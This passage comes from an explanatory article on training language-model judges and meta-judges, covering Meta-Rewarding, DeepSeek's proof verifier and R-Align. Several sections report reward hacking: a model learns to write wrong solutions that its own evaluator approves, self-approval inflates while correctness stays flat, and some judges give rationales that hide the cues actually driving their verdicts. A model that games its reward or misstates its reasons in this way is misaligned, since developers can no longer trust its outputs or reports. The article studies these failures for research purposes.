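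Wang and colleagues' remedy does not train the model's judging. It takes the rejected answer from the original model whenever one of that model's answers scores lowest, and it can take the chosen answer from a temporary copy of the model that has had one extra round of training. With about the same amount of computing, Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for ordinary Self-Rewarding. Most of the gain came from using the original model's answers as the rejected ones, which alone raised the win rate to 25.7%.

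These results don't rule out Wu and colleagues' explanation. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with those of a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, Auto-J, both methods produced clearly better policies. A 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J did about as well as self-judging. The judge's quality therefore matters even when the answers differ enough to learn from. Wang and colleagues did not try combining their remedy with training the judge.

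### Seven answers and eleven judgments

Meta-Rewarding adds pairs of judgments to the training data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples, then ran four rounds of training with 5,000 prompts each.

For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and judges every answer eleven times with the same five-point rubric. That makes about 385,000 judgments per round. The software averages the scores for each answer and pairs two answers for each prompt, much as in Self-Rewarding.

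The software then trains the judge on whichever of the seven answers has the most varied set of eleven scores. Wu and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the judge is unsure. Suppose some judgments give the £35 coat answer 5 points and others give it 2, while nearly all give the £36 answer 4. The software picks the £35 answer because the judgments of that answer differ enough for one to be clearly better than another.

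The same model now acts as the meta-judge. It receives the prompt, the answer, the rubric and two of the judgments. It explains how accurately each judgment applies the rubric, then picks the more accurate one. Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, and the model compares each pair in both orders, so there are up to 110 comparisons per prompt.

To counter position bias, the software gives less credit for a win from the position that wins more often:

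ω₁ = (wins in second position) / (all wins)

ω₂ = (wins in first position) / (all wins)

If the judgment shown first wins 60 of 100 comparisons, a win from first position counts 0.4 and a win from second position counts 0.6. Suppose the meta-judge compares judgments A and B in both orders. If it chooses A both times, A earns 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and B earns nothing. If it chooses whichever comes first, each earns 0.4, so neither is favoured.

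Swapping the order would produce that tie even without the weights. The weights affect which judgment comes out ahead mainly when one of the two comparisons has no winner, because the meta-judge declared a tie or the software could not read its reply. The judgment that won the other comparison then gets 0.4 if it was shown first and 0.6 if it was shown second.

The software next converts these credits into an Elo score, ε, for each judgment. If B_mn is the credit that judgment m earned against judgment n, it chooses the scores that maximise

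Σ B_mn · log[e^(ε_m − ε_n) / (1 + e^(ε_m − ε_n))]

The fraction is the predicted probability that m beats n. The best-fitting scores make the observed wins most likely, and a win against a strong judgment counts for more than a win against a weak one. The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores become a preference pair.

DPO then trains the model on the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgments together. The procedure never checks whether the preferred judgment is right, so when acting as a meta-judge, the model has to detect mistakes that it sometimes missed when judging.

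Comparing judgments is easier for the meta-judge than finding a mistake unaided, because one of the eleven judgments may point it out. If all eleven miss the mistake, the meta-judge can only choose between wrong judgments.

### Keeping the answers short

The judge tends to give long answers higher scores, so training on its scores would make answers longer every round. Wu and colleagues counter this when they choose the pairs of answers. The chosen answer is the shortest one with a score within ρ(S_max − S_min) of the highest score, and the rejected answer is the longest one with a score within the same distance of the lowest. Here S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for that prompt, and ρ is a setting between 0 and 1.

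For example, suppose the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4. The software pairs the shortest answer that scored at least 4.4 with the longest that scored 4.2 or less. At ρ = 0, it pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

This kept the average answer to 2,003 characters after four rounds, compared with 1,899 for the starting model. With ρ at 0 in the last round, the average was 2,212. The meta-judge also favoured long judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the preferred judgment was longer than 1,100 characters, or 1,000 in the second round.

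Length control is a rule imposed from outside the model, which the researchers added because they knew that language models overrate length. Meta-Rewarding needs no new human labels during its four rounds, but its initial judging examples included human rankings. *SERL* (2025), which used Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding as baselines, left out the initial fine-tuning on such examples because it counts as an external training signal.

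### Better answers than Self-Rewarding

Other papers usually quote the rise in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 22.9% to 39.4%. Much of that rise does not depend on the meta-judge, since Self-Rewarding reached 35.5% when Wu and colleagues ran it with their length control. The table shows both methods after each round.

| | AlpacaEval 2, Self-Rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
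|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Self-Rewarding with length control accounts for 12.6 of the 16.5 points gained on AlpacaEval 2, so the judge training accounts for at most the remaining 3.9.

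Most of that 4-point gap opened up in round 4, which is odd because Wu and colleagues used pairs of judgments only in rounds 1 and 2, and trained on answers alone in rounds 3 and 4. After round 3, the two methods were only 0.6 points apart. A better judge might have had a delayed effect, since it chooses the pairs that train the next version. But the settings for length control also differed. The researchers raised ρ from 0.32 to 0.4 in round 4 for Meta-Rewarding, but kept it at 0 for three rounds and then used 0.1 for Self-Rewarding. Raising Self-Rewarding's final setting to 0.3 gave 35.8%, so the last round's setting alone doesn't explain the gap, but nobody ran the two methods with identical settings throughout.

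Chance may also have contributed. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of roughly 3 points. On Arena-Hard, the final 95% confidence intervals overlap (26.8% to 31.2% for Meta-Rewarding and 25.3% to 29.5% for Self-Rewarding). Self-Rewarding was slightly ahead on that test after round 3. GPT-4 models graded the answers on both tests, and no people compared them.

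Wu and colleagues also tried choosing pairs of answers with a much larger outside judge, the 34-billion-parameter reward model Starling-RM-34B. After one round, the policy's win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. The researchers suspect that Starling favoured long answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the outside judge Auto-J 13B did better than self-judging, so an outside judge can help or hurt depending on its biases.

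### Little evidence of a better judge

Meta-Rewarding is supposed to improve answers by improving the judge, so Wu and colleagues tested the judging separately. They had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers by the starting model and kept the 170 pairs on which it gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. They also had each judge rank seven answers to a prompt, then checked whether GPT-4 agreed that the judge's top choice was better than its bottom one. Finally, they compared the judges' assessments with human rankings of 580 answers from Open Assistant.

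The table gives the agreement on each test, with ties counted as half. Guessing would score about 50%.

| | GPT-4, 170 fixed pairs | GPT-4, pairs chosen by the judge | Human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.95% | 55.80% | 62.81% |
| After judging examples | 51.48% | 61.66% | 63.20% |
| Self-Rewarding, round 2 | 52.67% | 54.89% | 64.14% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 55.05% | 61.57% | 66.64% |
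| Self-Rewarding, round 4 | 52.97% | 64.44% | 61.48% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 57.44% | 64.50% | 62.96% |

The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on the fixed pairs rose from 55.95% to 57.44% over four rounds of Meta-Rewarding, a gain of about two and a half pairs out of 170. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the test can't show whether the judge improved.

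Testing each judge on pairs it chose itself is closer to how training uses it, because training also takes the best and worst of seven answers. On these pairs, Meta-Rewarding improved on the starting model by almost 9 points, but Self-Rewarding, which used no pairs of judgments, finished within 0.06 points of it. Meta-Rewarding did improve sooner, and was ahead by almost 7 points after round 2. The judges were also tested on different pairs, so one that happened to choose answers of very different quality would agree with GPT-4 more easily.

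The judge's agreement with people rose to 66.64% after round 2, then fell to 62.96%, almost exactly where it began. The original release, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), acknowledges that the improvement did not last and that the judge improved little on answers from other sources. It suggests that the model's own answers had become too different from the human-written ones in the test. The 2025 version keeps the figures but leaves out both admissions.

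Meta-Rewarding did better than Self-Rewarding on all three tests, so the judge training may have helped a little. The differences are too small to show that it did, and they don't explain a 4-point gain in win rate. Training on the pairs of judgments could also have improved the answers directly. Chen and colleagues found that learning to judge improved answers in mathematics, though their judges learned from an answer key.

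### How the meta-judge became more biased

The meta-judge became more biased toward high scores after one round of training. When two judgments gave an answer different scores, it preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% of the time in round 2.

At that rate, the meta-judge could make nearly the same choices from the scores alone. A judgment that gives the £35 answer 5 points will almost always beat one that gives it 2, even when only the lower-scoring judgment identifies the mistake. Swapping the order of the judgments doesn't correct this bias, because each judgment keeps its score.

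Training on these pairs raised the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. Because the scale stops at 5, good answers have less room to rise than mediocre ones, so their scores move closer together and the judge produces more ties. The judge avoided some of these ties by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, even though the rubric allows only whole points.

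The shared parameters may explain why the bias grew so quickly. A model that has learned to give high scores will probably also prefer judgments with high scores when it acts as the meta-judge. It then creates more training pairs that favour high scores.

Position bias also grew. The meta-judge chose the judgment shown first in 44% of comparisons in round 1 and 68% in round 2. When the two judgments gave the same score, it chose the first one 88% of the time in round 2. Because it compared each pair in both orders, these round 2 rates mean that it contradicted itself on at least 36% of all pairs and at least three-quarters of pairs with equal scores. The weights can prevent these contradictions from favouring either judgment, but they can't recover which one was better.

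Wu and colleagues stopped training the judge after round 2 and say that position bias prevented further improvement in round 3, so the method worked as a loop for at most two rounds.

### Later attempts with similar models

Wu and colleagues' 2024 results come from one model with 8 billion parameters. A stronger model may be a better meta-judge, but another team found much the same problem with a model of the same size. In *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) trained a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B. They had it write ten judgments of each answer and compared several ways of turning these into preference pairs for DPO.

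In one version, a judgment counted as better if its score matched a reference score from the training data. In another, its score had to match the most common of the ten scores. In a third, the judge rated its own judgments from 1 to 5 for accuracy and reasoning. The judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of judges, was 0.68 before this training. Training on pairs chosen with reference scores raised it to 0.75, and training on pairs chosen by majority vote raised it to 0.72. With self-rated pairs, it reached 0.71 at most.

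Trivedi and colleagues investigated the poor result and concluded that their model could not act as a meta-judge. Like Wu and colleagues' model, it favoured judgments with higher scores. It did so even though it rated judgments one at a time, so pairwise comparison was probably not the cause of the bias. The reference scores were also easy to use, because the researchers already had them from the initial fine-tuning.

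Other fixes rely on agreement between judgments rather than a trained meta-judge. *CREAM* (2024) compares how successive versions of a self-rewarding model rank the same answers, and gives less weight to preferences where they disagree. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds that a model's written judgments often conflict with a second score, calculated from the probabilities the model gives to answers. It trains the model to make the two agree.

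Both methods should reduce random errors but, like a panel of judges, they can't detect an error that all the versions or scores share.

### When the answer key disagrees

Most tests of self-judging use another language model to decide whether the answers improved. Mathematics problems allow a stricter test, because an answer key can be used to check the model's judgments of its own work.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts and tested it on 1,319 problems from GSM8K. The share of its answers that the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Training had taught the model to write answers that it would accept.

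A control run used the same algorithm and data but replaced the model's verdicts with a comparison against the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between approved and correct answers hardly changed. The inflated approval therefore came from training on the verdicts rather than from DPO itself.

The damage depended on how lenient the judge was at the start. Qwen3-4B initially accepted 65% of its own wrong answers, while Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of its own, and the same training inflated Llama's approval rate less. A developer could measure a judge's leniency before training, using any set of questions with known answers.

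*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) found that self-judging helped slightly under one training method and did serious harm under another. The researchers trained a model on GSM8K problems it could already solve, so the judge had to rank answers by something other than correctness. With DPO, accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points when the model judged its own answers and by 7.7 when a stronger model judged them. Random scores lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

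Self-judging lowered accuracy from about 68% to 55% when the training method learned from the full ranking of the answers. The model's rankings had a correlation of −0.2 with the stronger judge's, so they were slightly worse than random. DPO used only the best and worst answers, so errors in the middle of the ranking probably affected it less. Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding also use only the best and worst answers, which may have protected them too.

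These two experiments trained only the answers, so they don't test whether a meta-judge would have helped.

A small amount of outside information may be enough to keep training from collapsing when a model judges its own work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model wrote solutions and was rewarded based on its own answers to questions about them. Accuracy rose at first, but with much longer training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Stopping early avoided the collapse, but the model's judgments could still be exploited. Training stayed stable when the evaluator received the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even only 1%.

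Open-ended requests have no correct answer to provide outside information, so it has to come from another source. *J-Zero* (2026), for example, labels some of its training pairs by which role wrote each answer, so those labels don't depend on the judge's opinion.

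## Rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdict

A judge can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose the judge in the coat example rejects the £35 answer because "a shop can't discount the same coat twice". The verdict matches the reference label, so training that checks only verdicts gives the judgment full reward. This also makes the judge more likely to repeat the bad reason, which would lead it to reject the correct answer, £36.

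A meta-judge can read a judge's reasons and withhold the reward if they are poor. The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding relied only on its own assessment. Two Chinese companies gave their meta-judges outside information. DeepSeek used experts' ratings of judgments, and StepFun used written reference reasons.

### How often the reasons are wrong

A judge that chooses between two verdicts is often right for the wrong reasons, because even a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often chose the better of two answers but gave reasons that didn't match people's. When models solved mathematics problems, they rarely reached the correct answer through invalid reasoning.

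The problem also affects judgments of mathematical proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* tested eleven models and settings on 888 proofs that experts had checked line by line. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting scored 73.3% when it got credit for any rejection of a flawed proof, but 55.1% when it also had to identify the error properly. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete reason. Across all eleven, scores dropped by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

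Some developers still reward judges for their verdicts alone. *ProofVerifier* (2026), for example, trains models to write a long analysis of a proof but bases the reward only on the final verdict.

### How DeepSeek trained its proof judge

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A proof has no final number for a program to check, so DeepSeek needed a judge, which it calls a verifier. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for 17,503 contest problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of these, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

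The verifier learned through GRPO to write an analysis of each proof, listing any flaws, and then give its own score. With s for the expert's score and s′ for the verifier's, the reward was

R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the reply has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the reported flaws exist.

The mathematicians therefore also rated some of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis. It gives 0 if every reported flaw is invented and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gives 1, or 0.5 if the analysis is badly worded or its score doesn't fit the flaws. The researchers then added this rating to the verifier's reward:

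R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

Suppose a short "proof" that the sum of two odd numbers is always even consists of only two examples, 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16. An expert would give it 0, because two examples don't prove a general claim. The table shows the reward each of four analyses of the proof would get.

| Flaws the verifier reports | Its score | Reward without R_meta | R_meta | Reward with R_meta |
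|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples don't prove the claim | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 + 9 is not 16 (invented) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to an analysis that missed an obvious error. It is instructed to check only the flaws the analysis reports. The verifier still loses its reward for the missed error, but through R_score, not the meta-verifier's score.

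The extra factor also changes which behaviour gets the higher reward when the verifier can't find a flaw. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because of a small gap that the verifier can't locate. Without the meta-verifier, the verifier gets a reward of 1 for inventing a flaw and scoring the proof 0.5, but only 0.5 for approving the proof. With the meta-verifier, it gets no reward for inventing a flaw and still gets 0.5 for approving the proof.

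Multiplying the rewards gives a verifier no feedback on its reasons when its score is completely wrong. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in judges that decide whether an image matches its description. It trained the judges to give verdicts and reasons as separate tasks with separate rewards. On a test of image judging, this led to slightly higher scores than multiplying the rewards, at 0.668 versus 0.661 for one judge and 0.680 versus 0.671 for the other.

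Zhang and colleagues also found a way to check reasons without a meta-judge. Their judge draws a box around the faulty part of the image, and a program measures how much that box overlaps the correct one. This worked about as well as having a model compare written explanations, and good writing can't raise the score. However, few written judgments can be checked this simply.

### Did the reasons improve?

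After training with the meta-verifier, the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before, and the average quality of its analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier had also supplied the reward, so its ratings were likely to rise whether or not experts would have rated the new analyses higher. Shao and colleagues report no expert ratings of them. The verifier could also have raised its ratings by reporting only the most obvious flaw in each proof, because the meta-verifier doesn't penalise omissions.

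Shao and colleagues did not compare proof-writing models trained with and without the meta-verifier either, so their results don't show how much it contributed. *AdvancedMathBench* provides a partial answer. It trained one verifier only on its verdicts and another on its reasons too, using a meta-verifier that compared each analysis with an expert's notes. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the first verifier rejected 67.3% of the flawed proofs and accepted 65.5% of the sound ones, while the second rejected 72.1% and accepted 66.1%.

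This test counted only verdicts, so the second verifier couldn't do better just by writing analyses that a meta-verifier scores highly. But the gain was small, fewer than five proofs. Improving the training data helped more. After the researchers added difficult proofs, and then sound proofs made by repairing flawed ones, the verifier accepted 81.4% of sound proofs and rejected 77.0% of flawed ones.

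### Paying the policy to admit its mistakes

DeepSeek next used the verifier to train a policy that writes proofs. The policy tended to overrate its own proofs when it assessed them in the same reply, so the researchers made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, which is again R_score times R_meta, with the verifier's score in place of the expert's.

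A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the policy describes its real flaws and scores it 0, but nothing if the policy calls it correct. A proof that deserves 0.5 earns 0.62 with an accurate self-assessment and 0.50 if the policy calls it perfect. A correct proof earns at least 0.76 whatever the policy writes about it, so the policy can't earn more by writing a bad proof and admitting its flaws.

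This formula treats a self-assessment as accurate if it agrees with the verifier. If both the policy and the verifier miss an error, the policy earns full reward for a wrong proof.

The policy can use its self-assessments to decide when to stop revising. Shao and colleagues had it revise its solutions to problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in 32 separate attempts per problem. The proofs it rated highest also scored well above average with the verifier.

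Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA later trained a model on proofs with largely the same reward design, but set the weight of the self-assessment to zero. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, they don't explain why, and they did not test the effect of removing it.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the policy improves, its errors become subtler, and experts need longer to find them. DeepSeek therefore automated the labelling of new proofs:

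1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a flaw m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm its findings.
3. The software takes the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the software discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

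A hypothetical example shows why the procedure needs both repeated analyses and a review of their findings. Suppose each analysis has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof and a 10% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound one, and the meta-verifier confirms 90% of real flaws and 10% of invented ones. If all errors are independent, the chances are as follows.

| | Flawed proof | Sound proof |
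|---|---|---|
| One analysis reports a flaw | 30% | 10% |
| At least one of eight reports a flaw | 94% | 57% |
| At least one of eight reports a confirmed flaw | 92% | 8% |
| At least two of eight report a confirmed flaw | 68% | 0.3% |

Eight analyses find most of the real flaws but raise a false alarm on 57% of sound proofs. Review cuts the false alarms to 8% and loses few of the real flaws. Requiring two confirmed reports (k = 2) almost eliminates false alarms, but it leaves 24% of flawed proofs with only one confirmed report, and these go to an expert or are lost. Another 8% of flawed proofs wrongly get a score of 1.

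In practice, the analyses are far from independent. The final verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* accepts a proof only if eight separate analyses all approve it. A single analysis approves 81.4% of sound proofs, so if errors were independent, all eight would approve only 19%. In fact, they approved 79.4%. Requiring all eight to approve also raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, but with independent errors it would have been almost 100%. Most of the eight analyses therefore repeat the same verdict, so repetition raises fewer false alarms than the table suggests but also finds fewer flaws.

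Repeating judgments without reviewing them can lead a system to reject many correct proofs, as happened with NVIDIA's verifiers. The system accepted a proof only if two models each judged it eight times and gave it full marks every time. Moshkov and colleagues checked this rule on 300 mostly difficult proofs, using a jury of three outside models to decide which were correct. The rule accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Rejecting so many correct proofs is tolerable in a search, because the system can revise a rejected proof and try again. But if the rule were used to label training data, it would mark most of the correct proofs in such a set as flawed.

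Even unanimous approval doesn't guarantee that a proof is right. A counterexample refutes the result of one of the 25 proofs that the system accepted, yet three versions of the model gave that proof full marks in all 24 of their judgments. A meta-verifier wouldn't have helped, since the judgments reported no flaw for it to review.

DeepSeek's procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with those of experts, but they give no figures. Because one model can act as both verifier and meta-verifier, the two may miss the same errors.

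A formal proof checker can provide labels that don't depend on a model's judgment. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Verifiers trained on these labels did better on four of five benchmarks than verifiers trained on human labels of mathematical reasoning. The human labels came from a different set of solutions, so the type of training example may explain part of the gain.

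### Results in mathematics contests

For the contests, DeepSeek combined the trained model with a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. This system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal performance. On the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant.

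Experts graded the final proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's own scores. The results show that a model trained this way can write difficult proofs, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed compared with the base model or the search.

NVIDIA's system entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Its roughly 415,000 training examples included 52,016 of meta-verification. The system's own verifiers and a jury of outside models both estimated a score of about 32. Their estimates were too high because they gave more credit to two proofs than the official graders, who had awarded one point to each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that model judges probably share a blind spot, since the jury included models from three other companies.

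### Two equally accurate judges

Reasons for preferring one chat answer to another are harder to check, because there may be no definite error to find. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues at StepFun, 2026) compared each judge's rationale with a reference rationale. It began with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on any of three benchmarks.

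The researchers used each judge to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. The judge compared the policy's answer with another model's answer to the same prompt and returned +1 if the policy's was better or −1 if it wasn't. The reward rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge also scored higher on average on separate tests, although it improved only on general conversation and got somewhat worse at mathematics, science, code and following precise instructions. The average test score of the policy trained with RRM-32B fell sharply.

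The judges' rationales offer a possible explanation. In one example, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and gives its advice in bullet points, while the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the first reply, but only because its bullet points are easier to scan. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points instead of sympathetic replies.

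Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with an unsound rationale / all correct verdicts

Their fidelity score is the share of all verdicts that are correct and also have a sound rationale:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

A meta-judge decides whether a rationale is sound by picking out the decisive points in the reference rationale and checking whether the judge's rationale includes them. A vague remark, such as that one answer is "more detailed", fails the check.

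On HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with human critiques, RRM-32B was right 74.7% of the time, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts had an unsound rationale, which gave it a fidelity score of 30.6%. Qwen3-14B was right 74.1% of the time, and 40.0% of its correct verdicts had an unsound rationale, so its fidelity score was 44.5%.

Across the judges used for training, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.366 with the trained policies' average score, while the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.947. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks.

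Much of this contrast depends on RRM-32B, which was accurate but trained a very bad policy. Lai and colleagues list full results for policies trained by six other judges. Across those six, the policy's performance has a correlation of about 0.81 with the judge's accuracy and 0.90 with its fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but its advantage is much smaller, and six policies are too few to establish it. The fidelity score is most useful here for spotting a judge like RRM-32B before using it to train a policy.

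### Training judges to give better reasons

R-Align is also the name of a training method. The judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and its rationale passes the meta-judge's check, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, the researchers trained other judges with the same settings but rewarded only their verdicts. They then used all the judges to train copies of Qwen3-8B, which averaged 53.9 on eight tests before this training. The table shows the judges' results on HelpSteer3 and the trained copies' averages on the eight tests.

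| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Trained policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
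| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |

Verdict-only training made the 14B judge more accurate but made its reasons worse. It barely changed the 8B judge's reasons, so it doesn't always make a judge's reasons worse. R-Align improved the reasons of both judges.

The policies trained with R-Align judges scored just over 2 points higher on average than those trained with verdict-only judges, but they did not do better on every test. With the 8B judges, R-Align raised the policy's score on AIME 2025 from 58.3 to 64.2 but lowered it on the instruction-following test IFBench from 30.3 to 26.9. Lai and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

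### Who decides what a good reason is

In this evaluation, Google's Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference rationales and decided whether each judge's rationale matched them. For two of the three benchmarks, Gemini was given a label saying which answer was better and had to explain why, so it would have justified a wrong label as readily as a right one. For the third, HelpSteer3, it combined critiques that people had written. Gemini also wrote the references used in training, but there GPT-OSS-120B checked the judge's rationales against them.

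A rationale could therefore score well because it resembles Gemini's way of judging. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%, compared with 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning turned on. Its lead could reflect either better judgment or a bias toward its own reasons.

People checked Gemini's decisions on a sample of 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, and their judgments agreed well with Gemini's (F1 = 0.904). But they judged whether each rationale was consistent with the reference, so the check provides little evidence about whether the reference gave the right reason.

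*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares judges' reasons with human-written ones. It splits the human critiques in HelpSteer3 into separate points, such as "omits the product name", and measures the share of these points that a judge also makes. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point. Training that rewarded only the verdict lowered this share from 25.1% to 21.1%, while rewarding both verdict and reasons raised it to 37.2%. On creative writing, where other people had written the reasons, verdict-only training lowered the share from 23.9% to 16.8%, while rewarding both raised it only to 25.3%. The harm from verdict-only training therefore carried over to a new kind of task more fully than the gain from rewarding both.

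After verdict-only training, 62% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. After training with both rewards, almost none did. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

In this study, a language model still had to match the reasons to the human points. Two quite different models gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.983), so the choice of model made little difference. Matching two short statements is easier than deciding from scratch whether a reason is sound.

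Human references are imperfect because two people can prefer the same answer for different but equally good reasons. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little in practice, since the strongest models mostly agree with the references. However, the references came from one of those models, so the agreement may partly reflect similar training.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, score rationales without using reference rationales. Their software breaks a rationale into separate claims and has language models score three things: whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the claims cover the important differences between the answers, and whether the claims justify the verdict. The rationale's quality is the geometric mean of the three scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, scores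 of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.43 and an ordinary average of 0.63.

The researchers used these scores to build preference pairs, including pairs in which both judgments had the correct verdict but one had better reasons. After DPO on these pairs, a Qwen3-8B judge scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, which both test verdicts. A version trained on the same source data for verdicts alone scored 73.5% and 48.3%. Rewarding good reasons can therefore improve verdicts even without reference reasons to copy, though the method still relies on models to assess the reasons.

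### When the stated reason isn't the cause

A meta-judge can check whether a reason is true and relevant, but it can't verify that the reason produced the verdict. A judge might choose the £36 answer because it comes first and then write that the second discount applies to £40. The verdict and the reason are both correct, so the judge receives full reward even though its choice depended on position.

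In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges mention the cues that influence their verdicts. They falsely dated one answer in each pair to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but its rationales never mentioned dates. For Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, the difference was 71 points, and its rationales never mentioned dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. All six judges in the study were older models.

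*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a similar test for explanations. The researcher changes only an irrelevant detail and checks whether the verdict or the rationale changes. A judge that passes is less likely to be inventing reasons for a choice it made on other grounds, at least for that detail.

Rewarding reasons may still make verdicts depend less on irrelevant details. Sun and colleagues measured how often their judges chose correctly in both orders of a pair. Training on reasons raised this share by up to 14.8 percentage points over the untrained judges, even though the training did not include swapped pairs or reward consistency.

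The policies in Lai and colleagues' experiments received only the judges' verdicts, as +1 or −1, without the rationales. If R-Align improved those policies, it must have done so by changing the verdicts, whether or not the stated reasons were the real causes. A mismatch between stated reasons and real causes matters more to a developer who reads the rationales to find out what a judge rewards. Such a developer could not have learned from GPT-4o's rationales that it preferred answers with a newer date.

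## Keeping the judge up to date with the model it scores

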